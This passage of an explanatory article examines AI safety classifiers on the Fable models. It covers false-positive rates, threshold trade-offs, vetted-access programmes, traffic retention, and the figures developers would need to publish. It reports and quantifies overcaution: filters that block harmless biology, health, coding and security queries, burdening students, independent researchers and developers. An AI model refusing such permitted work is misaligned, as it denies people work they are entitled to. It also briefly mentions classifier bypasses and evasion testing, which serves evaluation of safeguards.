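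Anthropic's help page *Cyber Verification Program* says that the security programme is open to people on paid plans but not the free one, and that its earlier version covered Opus and Sonnet models but not Mythos. A security professional outside the small partner programme therefore waited almost four months after the June launch for access to Mythos through this route. Vetting should be fairly easy for specialists with an employer and a clear job title, but it is probably harder for a self-taught security researcher or a student whose project happens to involve toxins.

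### Whether better classifiers will solve the problem

The large fall in blocks since June doesn't prove that the classifiers make fewer mistakes. In the threshold example, moving from the middle threshold to the high one cuts false flags by 90% but also lets through 20 more dangerous queries out of every 100. Anthropic says Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as Fable 5.1's. To check this, an outsider would need to know what share of dangerous queries each version misses.

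Progress can also reverse, as it did in July when the fix for one bypass made routine coding worse. And models gain safeguards as they become more capable. Opus 5 has no fallback for biology questions, but Anthropic gave Opus 5.5 biology classifiers similar to Fable 5's because the newer Opus model is better at biology. A user who chose an Opus model to avoid Fable's filters may encounter similar ones after upgrading.

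### Who bears the remaining cost

Everyone would benefit from preventing a biological attack, but the safeguards mostly burden people whose ordinary work resembles an attacker's. People with vetted access avoid much of this burden. It falls most heavily on independent researchers, students in sensitive fields, and small developers whose software stops working when the model unexpectedly refuses a query. The safeguards could also harm people who never use the model, such as patients who would have benefited from research that Fable wouldn't help with. Anthropic considers biology and medicine the greatest opportunity for AI.

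Some safeguards burden even users who never trigger a filter. When it launched Fable 5, Anthropic began keeping all traffic on models of this class for 30 days to look for attacks spread across many queries. It promised to log any staff access to this data and not to train models on it. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests abstract reasoning, still declined to run its verified tests because it would have had to hand over its private questions. By September, Anthropic was offering business customers safeguards it described as equivalent to keeping no data.

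### What developers would need to publish

A statement that blocks fell by 55% leaves out most of what someone would need to judge a safeguard. A fair judgement would require at least four figures, measured in the same way before and after every change:

1. The share of harmless queries blocked in each field, with everyday health questions separate from professional biology, and routine coding separate from security work.
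2. The share of those blocks that were deliberate. The Fable 5.1 system card defines false positives as uses that the classifier "is not intended to block", so a count on that definition could leave out harmless queries in the safety margin.
3. The share of dangerous queries that get through, both when people ask plainly and when skilled testers try to evade the classifier.
4. The difference in quality between the answers users got after a fallback and the ones they would otherwise have had.

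The first two figures are fairly easy to estimate. If reviewers read a random sample of 1,000 flagged queries and found 18 dangerous ones, the developer could be 95% confident that between about 1% and 3% of flags were correct. Real traffic contains too few dangerous queries to estimate the third figure, how many get through, so the developer would have to test the safeguards on a fixed set of dangerous queries. It could publish the results and keep the queries secret.

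Outsiders can measure some false positives. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* sent Fable 5 harmless multiple-choice questions from a standard academic test, with Opus 4.8 as a control, and counted how many the classifier blocked. According to the paper, Anthropic can change the classifier at any time without changing the model, so the rates apply only to the time of the test. Developers could help by numbering each version of a classifier and announcing when it changes.

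At the middle threshold in the opening example, there are about 56 false flags for each dangerous query caught. If each false flag wastes five minutes, users lose about 4.6 hours per dangerous query caught. Most dangerous queries wouldn't have led to an attack, so suppose that only one in 1,000 would. Preventing one attack then takes about 4,600 hours of users' time, or between two and three years of one person's working time. That is very little time to give up to stop a biological attack, but a lot to stop a petty fraud. The estimate leaves out research that nobody did because the model wouldn't help, which may be the largest loss and is the hardest to count.
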